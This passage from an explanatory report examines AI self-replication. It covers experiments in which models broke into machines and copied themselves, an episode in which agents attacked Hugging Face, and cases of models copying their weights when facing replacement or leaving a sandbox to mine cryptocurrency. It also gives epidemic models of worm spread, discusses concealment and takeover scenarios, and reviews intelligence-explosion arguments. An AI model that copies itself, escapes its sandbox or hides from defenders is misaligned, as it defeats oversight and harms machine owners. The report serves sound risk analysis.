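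Bailey also doubts that the threat is as new as it looks. In 2016, the Mirai botnet spread across routers and cameras with different types of processor, but each new type required human work. He thinks AI might take over that work and "change the economics between attackers and defenders", but he did not find Anthropic's demonstration of this compelling.

### How easy the tests were

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's study more bluntly. Nolan reports that Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. In his view, the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed.

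All the studies made the task easier in some way, but they did not all leave out the same difficulties:

| Study | Did the researchers make the targets easy? | Did they tell the model to replicate? | Did it copy its own weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | Yes, the model already had access | Yes | Yes |
| Black and colleagues, 2025 | They set separate tasks, with no complete attack | Yes, one step at a time | Not as part of a complete process |
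| Air and colleagues, open-weight models, 2026 | Yes, each had one simple flaw and no further defences | Yes | Yes |
| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT models, 2026 | Yes, in the same way | Yes | No, they copied Qwen3.5-122B |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Partly, with common weaknesses on every machine | Yes, they built it as a worm | Only onto machines with a suitable processor |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, the devices required no login | Yes | No, GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model |

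Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in attacking computer systems to test their security, compared the targets in Palisade's experiment to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he accepts that the work was valuable and probably the first of its kind, but argues that even moderate monitoring in a real company would make the results look much less frightening. A model that sent 100 gigabytes across the network each time it entered a new machine would be very noticeable.

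The amount of data an agent must transfer is an obstacle, but it is shrinking. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up about 54 gigabytes, and it did better than a model more than four times its size. An agent that downloads the weights from a public site doesn't have to send them between company servers, though a watchful administrator could still notice the download.

The targets were easy, so the success rates are a poor guide to what would happen outside the laboratory, but that does not explain why the rates rose. Palisade tested two Anthropic models released nine months apart on the same target, and Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also thought this trajectory was the new part of the study. Models might still improve more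 slowly against defended machines, where a single mistake can alert someone, and none of these experiments measured that.

### Small models by the end of 2026

Anthropic tracked how fast small open-weight models had been improving and estimated that, at the same rate, one would match GLM-5.2's performance on the replication test by the end of 2026. In a passage that Digital Trends quotes, the company added that small models able to carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The forecast is about how well small models would do in a simplified test, not how far AI would spread to household devices by that date.

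Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would not have expected to be seriously worried until the summer of 2027. He acknowledged that Anthropic's staff might know more about current research. Both estimates assume that recent progress will continue, and neither is based on a small model having already done what was forecast.

Palisade's results make the forecast more believable, since Qwen3.6-27B is below Anthropic's limit of 30 billion weights and had copied itself from end to end five months earlier. But the machines it copied itself between had powerful data-centre processors and plenty of memory. The harder problem for a small model may be running on a device that can barely hold it. The clearest confirmation would be a model of that size completing Anthropic's eight-device test, then doing it again with its own weights on real devices with ordinary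 protection.

While models have been getting better at copying themselves, Anthropic and OpenAI have reduced the role of this ability in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic weakened that provision in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so the ability no longer affects whether it can release a model. Neither company's rules would have covered Llama or Qwen, which other companies make.

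### Whether models copy themselves unasked

In all the experiments so far, the researchers wanted the AI to copy itself. The results therefore provide little evidence about the second premise, since an AI that spreads because someone told it to may have no goal of its own that conflicts with human safety. Evidence on whether AI systems tend to copy themselves has to come from tests in which they can do so but nobody has asked them to.

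Air and colleagues cite two studies in which AI models tried to copy themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of machines that work together and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves.

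Both results fit instrumental convergence, but at least some of Zhang's could have a more ordinary explanation. Engineers who run a cluster routinely start extra copies of a program when it is overloaded. A model that learned from their writing might do the same without any interest in its own survival. That would still be a problem if the copies multiplied beyond what anyone had approved, but clear limits would correct it much more easily than they would correct a persistent effort to avoid replacement.

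Models also differ in whether they agree to replicate when asked. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 56%, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 10% and Qwen3.6-35B never did. The researchers presented the request in several ways, including as a game, a security exercise and a safety evaluation, so the rates partly reflect each model's response to the wording. A refusal suggests that training has taught the model to treat such requests as harmful, but it doesn't guarantee restraint when the model has its own reason to copy itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite recognising that what they were doing was wrong.

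A model's refusals offer even less protection against people who want to release a self-copying model. Canal told Engadget that nobody has found a robust way to make an open-weight model refuse to act as a worm. His company and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found that almost all published methods for removing a model's safeguards work.

Outside these tests, agents have sometimes sought resources without permission. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. Mining uses computing power to earn money. Both resources would help a system copy itself, but this agent did not install itself anywhere else.

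The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face could run their own code on the company's servers, which gave them some opportunity to copy themselves. Investigators reported no attempt to install a model there. This is only weak evidence that the agents were not inclined to replicate, because they may not have had access to their weights, and another copy would not have helped them much when they were already running in large numbers at OpenAI's expense.

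## How fast a self-copying AI could spread

The copying experiments show that a model can sometimes set up another working copy of itself. Whether the copies would keep multiplying depends on how quickly each one makes more and how quickly people remove them. Epidemiologists use the same two rates to predict whether a disease will spread, and security researchers have long applied their equations to computer worms.

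### A simple model of an outbreak

Suppose each infected host causes b new infections a day, and people clean up infected hosts at a rate of g a day, so that a host stays infected for 1/g days on average. While most vulnerable hosts are still uninfected, two formulas describe the outbreak:

R = b / g

doubling time = ln 2 / (b − g)

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes before someone cleans it. The outbreak grows exponentially if R is above one and dies out if R is below one. The natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, is about 0.69.

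If each copy of an AI makes one new copy every three days and stays on its machine for 14 days on average, the daily copying rate b is 1/3 and the daily removal rate g is 1/14. R is then about 4.7, and the number of copies doubles every 2.6 days. One copy would become a million after about 20 doublings, or 53 days. Halfway through that period there would be only about a thousand copies, so people might not realise how serious the outbreak was until near the end of the 53 days.

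If people clean each machine after two days instead, R falls to about 0.67. The number of copies drops from 1,000 to about 500 in four days, and the outbreak dies out, although the AI copies itself as quickly as before. The outbreak grows only if machines stay infected for more than three days, the time it takes each host to infect another.

These formulas describe averages, so an outbreak that starts with a single copy can still die out by chance. In a standard version of the model, the probability of this is 1/R, or about 21% in the first example. If ten copies escape together, the probability that all their lines die out is less than one in a million.

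Exponential growth also has to slow down as vulnerable hosts run out. If there are N vulnerable hosts and I of them are infected, only a share 1 − I/N of the attempts reach an uninfected machine:

change in I per day = b × I × (1 − I/N) − g × I

Suppose N is two million, roughly the size of the Kimwolf botnet. With the rates from the first example, the AI reaches a million hosts after 57 days instead of 53, then levels off at about 1.6 million, where new infections only replace the ones that people remove. This assumes that a cleaned machine can be reinfected, for example if its owner restarts it but keeps the same weak password. If the clean-up also repairs the flaw, the outbreak peaks with about 46% of the machines infected at once, then declines to zero after infecting about 99% of them in total.

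### Four ordinary worms

In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto an internet of perhaps 60,000 machines. Eugene Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* (1988) describes how it got in through flaws in common Unix programs and through weak passwords. It could run on only two families of computer, yet it is usually estimated to have reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the total, though nobody measured this properly. The worm often started new copies on machines that already had one, which overloaded them and made the outbreak obvious within hours.

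The Code Red worm attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. According to *Code-Red* (2002), by David Moore, Colleen Shannon and colleagues, it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, and more than 2,000 a minute at its peak. It stopped spreading largely because its author had programmed it to switch at midnight to attacking the White House website.

Slammer, released in January 2003, was much faster. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues found that infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached over 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes, before anyone could organise a response. After about three minutes its growth slowed, because its own traffic had filled the network connections it needed. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic alone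 disrupted cash machines and airline flights.

The Mirai malware (2016) spread among routers, cameras and video recorders. Early versions tried 64 common combinations of default username and password, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). Manos Antonakakis and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. The criminals who controlled it aimed one attack at Sony's PlayStation Network that also hit Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites. According to Engadget, this knocked Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other services offline for many users in the United States and Europe.

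Microsoft had published fixes before the Code Red and Slammer outbreaks, but too few owners had installed them. The same happened in 2017 with WannaCry and NotPetya. Guan and colleagues note that a patch for the flaw both worms exploited had been available for months, and that NotPetya still caused more than $10 billion in damage. In the model, slow patching keeps N large long after people know how to reduce it.

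### Why a model cannot move like Slammer

Slammer was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, so it fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. The target didn't have to reply, so an infected server could send packets to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry about 30,000 packets a second. Code Red had to wait for each target to answer, which helps explain why it was so much slower.

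Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that copied itself in Palisade's tests, takes up about 54 gigabytes, more than 130 million times as much as a Slammer packet. Sending it takes 72 minutes at 100 megabits a second, or 12 hours over a home connection that uploads at 10 megabits a second.

If bandwidth were the only limit and every copy constantly sent itself to new machines at 100 megabits a second, the number of copies could double every 72 minutes, about as fast as Mirai grew at first. But an AI must also find a suitable machine, break in, install the right software and work out what to do at each step, which takes a long time on slow hardware. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that, according to Anthropic, a worm on low-powered devices might need days for parts of the process.

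A worm can avoid some of this by sending only its agent software to weaker machines, as the Toronto worm did. But if it infects weak machines faster than strong ones, more of them must share the same processors, and each new attack takes longer.

### The AI experiments on the same scale

Palisade's chain of three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If every copy had kept attacking new machines at that rate, eight machines would have been running the model at the end instead of four, and a million after about 18 hours. However, each copy attacked only one machine, so the number of copies grew steadily, one at a time, rather than exponentially. Reaching a million that quickly would also require a million machines with a data-centre processor and an easily exploited flaw, and every attack would have to succeed.

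Attempts usually failed. Air and colleagues also ran tests in which the model had to start the next attacker itself, and these produced a working copy in only 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B. But a low success rate does not by itself stop an outbreak, because R is the total number of copies a host makes before someone removes it. An AI that makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 6% of the time produces about 1.4 copies a day, so R is above one even if each host lasts only a day. Failed attacks help defenders mainly by alerting them, so they remove the host sooner.

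The Toronto worm reached 20.4 machines on average in a week. Starting from one machine, that is a little over four doublings, or one about every 1.6 days. Growth slows early on a network of 33 machines, though, because targets run out. Nobody was trying to remove the worm, so g was zero. The experiment therefore gives some evidence of how fast such a worm can enter machines, but not of whether R would stay above one in a network with active defenders.

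Anthropic's estimate for household devices is the only one of the three that concerns exponential growth outside a laboratory. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, its researchers write that a self-copying AI on these devices might spread slowly, "with a doubling time of days". Digital Trends changed this to roughly one day. Growing from one copy to a million would take about 20 days if the number doubled daily, but 60 days if it doubled every three days and 140 if it doubled weekly. The Korea Times also reports Anthropic's condition that each infected device would have to infect enough others, meaning that R would have to be above one.

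| Program | How fast it multiplied | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Nobody measured it | About 6,000 machines, by a rough estimate |
| Code Red, 2001 | Doubled about every 37 minutes at first | More than 359,000 machines in 14 hours |
| Slammer, 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | At least 75,000 machines, most within 10 minutes |
| Mirai, 2016 | Doubled about every 75 minutes at first | About 600,000 devices at its peak |
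| Chain run by Air and colleagues, 2026 | One copy about every 54 minutes | Three copies, on machines chosen in advance |
| Worm built by Guan and colleagues, 2026 | A little over four doublings in a week | 20.4 of 33 test machines on average |
| Anthropic's estimate for household devices, 2026 | Would double in a matter of days | No spread outside the laboratory |

### What greater intelligence would change

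A more intelligent AI could find more vulnerable hosts (raising N in the model), enter them faster (raising b) and stay on them longer (lowering g).

A single patch may protect most of the machines an ordinary worm can infect, but a much smaller share of those vulnerable to an AI that can switch to other flaws. A larger pool of vulnerable machines also makes spread faster, because an attacker that searches at random finds one sooner.

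Once an outbreak is growing strongly, entering new machines faster has the greatest effect on its spread. If the AI in the first example made a copy every 1.5 days instead of every three, it would reach a million hosts in about 23 days instead of 53. If it still copied every three days but stayed on each machine for 28 days instead of 14, it would reach a million only about six days sooner than in the first example.

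Slower removal matters most when R is close to 1. In the second example, where people clean up after two days, the outbreak dies out. If the AI hides well enough to last four days, R rises from 0.67 to 1.33 and the number of copies doubles about every eight days. A modest improvement in concealment or detection could therefore determine whether an outbreak grows or dies out. Defenders can also use AI to find infections and to repair flaws before a worm reaches them.

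When internet providers quarantined homes infected with Mirai, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, compared with 74% when they did not notify customers, according to NDTV. If clean-up happened at a constant rate, an infection lasted about 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without it. An AI that copied itself every three days would then have an R of about 1.8 with quarantine and 3.5 without it. At that copying rate, quarantine would slow the spread considerably but not end it. If each copy took a week to make another, quarantine would bring R below one. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which stayed only in working memory, but an AI might find a way to survive a restart.

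### Processors, money and detection

Even a very intelligent AI would need computers to run on, and many devices are weakly protected. DoNews reports that in March 2026 American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices in total. But Anthropic's estimate for the Kimwolf botnet implies that three million such devices would have about as much computing power as 60 data-centre processors at most. An AI could infect all of them and still do less thinking than a medium-sized company's AI system.

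The best models need powerful processors. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that advanced chips are scarce and that AI agents would need human help to get many more of them. An expert quoted in Live Science thinks a model as powerful as Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so many resources. For an AI of that kind, N is the number of poorly guarded data-centre systems. There are far fewer of these than cheap cameras, and data-centre owners have good reason to monitor their use.

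Money might limit the spread, depending on how the AI gets its processors. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, says a traditional botnet costs little to keep running, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and compute. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet", because the company behind a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and somebody has to pay for the compute to run an open-weight model.

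Guan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about cost. Their worm runs on hijacked processors, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Lee's argument is therefore weaker when applied to worms that can find powerful machines to hijack. Guan and colleagues put some of these machines in their test network, but a worm on the real internet might find too few and have to run slowly or pay for computing power.

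If a self-copying AI had to pay for its own computing, its profits would limit how fast it could spread. Suppose a copy rents a processor for $2 an hour, or about $1,440 a month. It has to earn that much to keep running, and twice as much to support a second copy. If copies usually earned less than their rent, their numbers would fall even if no one tried to stop them. As they multiplied, they might also compete for the same paid work or fraud victims, which would reduce their profits.

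Spreading quickly makes an AI easier to detect. The Slammer worm was obvious, but it reached most of its targets before anyone could respond. A model that needs an hour to send itself to one machine would give defenders much more time, and the transfer itself could attract attention. The AI could download its weights from a public website instead, but the website's operator could remove the file. It could also spread slowly enough to pass for ordinary traffic, but a long doubling time gives people more chances to discover it before it has made many copies. An AI would be most dangerous if it combined slow growth with very good concealment.

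### METR's analysis of rogue replication

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines a similar danger. Air and colleagues summarise it as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. In METR's scenario, a model gets out of its developer's control, for instance because someone steals or releases its weights. Copies of it then make money, perhaps through online fraud, and spend it on more processors. They spread across many hidden groups of machines so that the authorities cannot shut them all down. METR found no decisive barrier to the number of copies becoming very large.

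The agents in this scenario can spread without a fast worm because they can rent or buy machines instead of breaking into each one, though their growth then depends on income. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, described a similar route in Boston 25 News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. An AI could arrange to run on a cloud provider's processors, either paying for the service itself or going unnoticed by the people who pay. Its developer could no longer switch it off, and it could then expand by hacking more machines or obtaining money such as Bitcoin.

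Models have become much better at parts of this process since METR wrote. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in the two years to December 2025. Open-weight models also came closer to the best commercial ones, and if a model that anyone can download is good enough, METR's scenario no longer requires a theft. The Palisade and Toronto experiments then showed models breaking into machines and installing copies in one continuous process, which METR had discussed only as a future possibility.

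The evidence is much weaker for the later stages of METR's scenario. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The 2026 experiments used easy targets, and none tested whether an AI could earn enough money to run a growing number of copies, or keep them running for months while people tried to remove them.

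### Amodei's botnet forecast

The best-known forecast of rapid spread is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei considered what might have happened if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been more capable but no better behaved. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm like that might be able to take over the whole internet, using a botnet that people could not easily remove, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not say that a swarm would do this.

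Many security specialists were unconvinced. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, told Sabin that the idea was "far-fetched" and complained that people can assert any science-fiction plot if they don't have to show how it would happen. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Amodei does not define the term or explain how the swarm would get from a break-in at one company to control of the internet.

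Time would limit a self-copying AI's spread less than the number of vulnerable devices and people's efforts to stop it. Going from one infected device to more than four billion takes 32 doublings, which would take 96 days if the number doubled every three days, or about seven and a half months if it doubled every week. But this calculation assumes that almost every device is vulnerable and that people never catch up with the infection. The four botnets that the authorities acted against in March 2026 had infected less than a tenth of one percent of four billion devices.

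Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out that the internet runs on varied equipment, with routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip," he told CBS News. Such variety limited the Morris worm, since most kinds of computer were immune to it. Variety offers less protection against a worm that adapts to each machine, as the Toronto worm did, but an AI would still have to find a flaw in each kind of system, including well-defended ones.

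The argument about scarce processors is weaker if the AI doesn't have to run on the machines it hijacks. A swarm could stay in a data centre and write ordinary malware, small enough to spread at Mirai's speed and run on a cheap camera. Researchers at the company Calif have already used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the owners' contacts without anyone clicking on anything, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Sabin. People could stop a swarm that stayed in a data centre by shutting down the models there, as OpenAI eventually did in July. The botnet might survive, but without the models it would lose its ability to adapt.

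An attacker might not need to spread from machine to machine. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In 2024, a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to Boston 25 News. In the epidemic model, a compromised provider would be like a single host that infected millions of others on the same day. The attacker would gain only the machines that use that provider's software, which are far fewer than all the machines on the internet.

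Critics also question whether the forecast should rest on the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test with safeguards switched off. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, attributes it to negligence, not to a super-capable AI going rogue, according to Boston 25 News. This is a good reason to doubt that the agents were close to taking over anything. But it does not contradict Amodei, who acknowledges that the incident did little economic damage. He bases his forecast on how quickly he expects models to improve, and developers could be negligent again with a stronger model.

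Anthropic's October study of household devices was the first public attempt to fill in the missing steps, and it changed few minds. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried about a worm that could improvise ways into new devices. If the study's estimated doubling time is right, a household worm could grow very large within Amodei's period. But it would have little computing power and would be very different from a swarm of the best models.

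A literal takeover of the internet by September 2027 therefore looks very unlikely. An AI would have to overcome the variety of the world's equipment, the shortage of processors and the efforts of defenders within a year, and no experiment has come close to doing any of these. A botnet of several million devices, built or run by AI, is much more plausible, since criminals have assembled networks of that size with far simpler tools. Its damage could be serious, although even $200 billion would be roughly twenty times the estimated cost of NotPetya. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News, speaking of a larger version of the Hugging Face attack, that "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster".

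## How fast an AI's abilities could grow

Copying gives an escaped AI more machines to run on, but it doesn't make any copy more intelligent. Harm could also happen faster than people could respond if AI systems improved so quickly that people had little experience with one generation before the next arrived.

If AI improves slowly, its early failures serve as warnings. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, and OpenAI could study their records before training stronger models. If AI takes decades to get from that level to superintelligence, people will see many more failures and have time to learn from them, although they may ignore them. If it takes a few weeks, the next serious failure might involve a system nobody can stop. Yudkowsky's claim that developers would have to succeed on the first attempt is much more plausible in that case.

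Writers on AI call the passage from human-level ability to superintelligence a "takeoff". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. The speed of a takeoff is separate from its date, so human-level AI could be a century away and still lead to superintelligence within a week.

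A takeoff could look sudden even if progress were steady. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction written in 2016, gives a hypothetical example in which computers gain two points a year on an intelligence scale. If an average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, computers need 50 years to get from one to the other. But people differ much less from one another than they do from other animals, so a better scale might put rats at 30, an average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. Computers would then cross the gap in a year. Something similar happened in the board game Go. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Go is only one skill, though, and nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence in general.

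### Good's argument in three premises

Chalmers divides Good's reasoning into three claims, each of which assumes that no disaster or deliberate decision gets in the way:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, and he allows centuries for the first claim. He supports that claim by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do so faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom replied that evolution may have produced it only through extraordinary luck. Intelligent creatures will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however rarely it does so elsewhere.

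The second claim depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce much cleverer children. Machine learning is easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. They have done both many times with language models, so the claim seems fairly likely to be true if human-level AI comes from the same methods.

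Most of the disagreement is about the third claim, which rests on Good's idea that each machine could design a better one. For these improvements to add up to a large increase, each gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and admits that it may fail. For example, a 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would be better than the last, but intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

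The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains of this kind never reach superintelligence. Chalmers answered that in his argument, a new generation counts only if it improves on the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether machines would keep making improvements that large.

The argument assumes that one ability, such as programming, can help to increase itself, and that this ability has some connection to the ones people worry about. It does not assume that intelligence is a single quantity. An AI might become a far better programmer without becoming much better at persuading people or running a factory. The scenario would then depend on how much harm a brilliant programmer could do.

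### A growth equation

Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a ratio:

speed of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Design effort includes the work of both people and the AI itself, weighted by quality. Difficulty is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Once the AI does nearly all the work, doubling its ability doubles the effort. Progress then speeds up if the next doubling is less than twice as hard as the last one, and slows down if it is more.

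A simple equation captures this:

change in A per month = c × A^p

A is the AI's ability, c is a constant that sets the initial pace, and p measures the returns to ability. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Returns (p) | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as able |
|---|---|---|---|
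| 0.5 | 2.8 times as much | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years |
| 1 | Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 40 months |

If p is below one, ability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer. If p is exactly one, growth is exponential. If p is above one, growth is hyperbolic, which means the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, 41 months in this example. No real machine could become infinitely able, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point, but that point could be far above the human level.

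Yudkowsky described an extreme case in 1996, in which the designers of faster computers are programs running on those computers. If they need two years of thinking to double the computers' speed, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. Every later doubling would also happen within four years of the start. This assumes that each doubling needs no more work than the last, which corresponds to a p of 2.

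In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence also grows hyperbolically. Thorstad reports that it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. If it kept doubling every 7.5 months instead, a thousandfold increase would take more than six years. So a modest disagreement about returns can lead to a very large disagreement about how much warning people would get.

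### Simulated worlds and subjective time

Chalmers's article drew 26 published responses, and he counted only four as wholehearted endorsements of a singularity. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, one of the milder sceptics, argued in effect that the case for an intelligence explosion is also a case that we will never see one. If superintelligence is likely, the argument goes, then earlier civilisations have probably produced it already, and superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that we are probably living in one. Our creators would then have reason to destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.

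Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unwatched, as scientists' simulations do today, and would pose little danger to their creators. He also pointed out that his premises already exclude disasters such as destruction by our creators. The reply works, but it shows that the argument covers only what would happen if nothing intervened. A forecast also has to estimate how likely something is to intervene.

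The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, one of the four supporters, asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) how an intelligence explosion would look from inside and outside. Machines in a simulated society would not notice it speeding up, because their own thoughts would speed up equally. To them, the outside world would seem to slow down. People outside would see the machines change faster and faster, until the changes were too fast to follow.

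People could respond only at human speed, which would put them at a disadvantage against faster-thinking machines. But the machines would also have to wait for events in the physical world. A machine thinking a thousand times faster than a person could do almost three years' worth of human thinking while waiting for a one-day laboratory experiment to finish. If progress depended on many such experiments, faster thinking would help much less than Yudkowsky's example suggests.

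### When good ideas run out

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines could approach human intelligence, but thinks nobody has justified the assumed growth rates. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are warier and live deeper. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

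*Summary*, an account of Thorstad's paper, stresses that even a slight decline in successive gains can add up over many generations. If the first generation improves by 10%, and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (9%, then 8.1%, and so on), ability never reaches three times its starting level.

He also warns against assuming that a growth curve will continue. For much of the twentieth century, the world's population grew exponentially or faster, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

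Thorstad's evidence on computer chips, however, can also support the view that an AI's abilities could grow quickly. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, making chips roughly three million times as capable, but keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. If chips had been doing the research, and their research output had grown even a small fraction as fast as their capacity, they could have supplied the extra effort many times over. The drug industry has no such feedback loop, since a new drug doesn't help anyone discover the next one.

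Falling research productivity therefore does not rule out an explosion, but AI researchers would have to improve faster than new ideas became harder to find. Thorstad is right that advocates have to provide evidence of this for AI, and that it must hold over a very wide range of abilities, so a few years of fast progress would not be enough.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, answers recent sceptics partly by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. That seems correct for this scenario, because people could lose control of an AI during a burst of progress even if the burst later ended.

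### Improving software on the same machines

New chips require factories, which take years to build. AI might improve much faster by finding better software for the chips it already has. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat software improvement as one of three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to measure whether AI-driven software progress could sustain itself. They assume that AI does all AI research and that hardware stays fixed. Their main quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles in ability when the total research effort so far doubles. Growth accelerates if r is above one and slows if r is below one. In the earlier equation, p = 2 − 1/r.

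Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next ones take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would be over in less than three months unless r fell. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would still become about 30 times as capable in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the yearly gain when they wrote. People would have to deal with that pace when the systems were already as good as the best human researchers.

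Past estimates of r range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson think the estimate for image recognition is the most relevant. Its central figure is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their own estimate because these studies leave out some kinds of progress, such as better ways of using a finished model, and settle on roughly 1 to 4, with great uncertainty.

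The evidence is weaker than that range suggests. The image-recognition study measured research effort by the number of researchers, but those researchers also had more computing power every year. If the extra experiments this allowed produced much of the progress, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would do worse than the figures imply. The upward adjustments are also matters of judgement, and without them the plausible range for image recognition includes values at which growth would slow down.

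Research uses a great deal of compute. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for results. They might also think too much alike. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson's co-author argued that copies of one talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company hiring ordinary people gets weaker candidates as it expands. A critic replied that the copies would all have the same blind spots.

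Training a new model can also take months. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training, so AI could shorten both as it went along. This is a good reply to the claim that such delays make acceleration impossible, but it gives little support to a takeoff lasting hours or days, which would require enormous gains without a long training run. If software alone did drive an explosion, Eth and Davidson expect dramatically more advanced systems within months.

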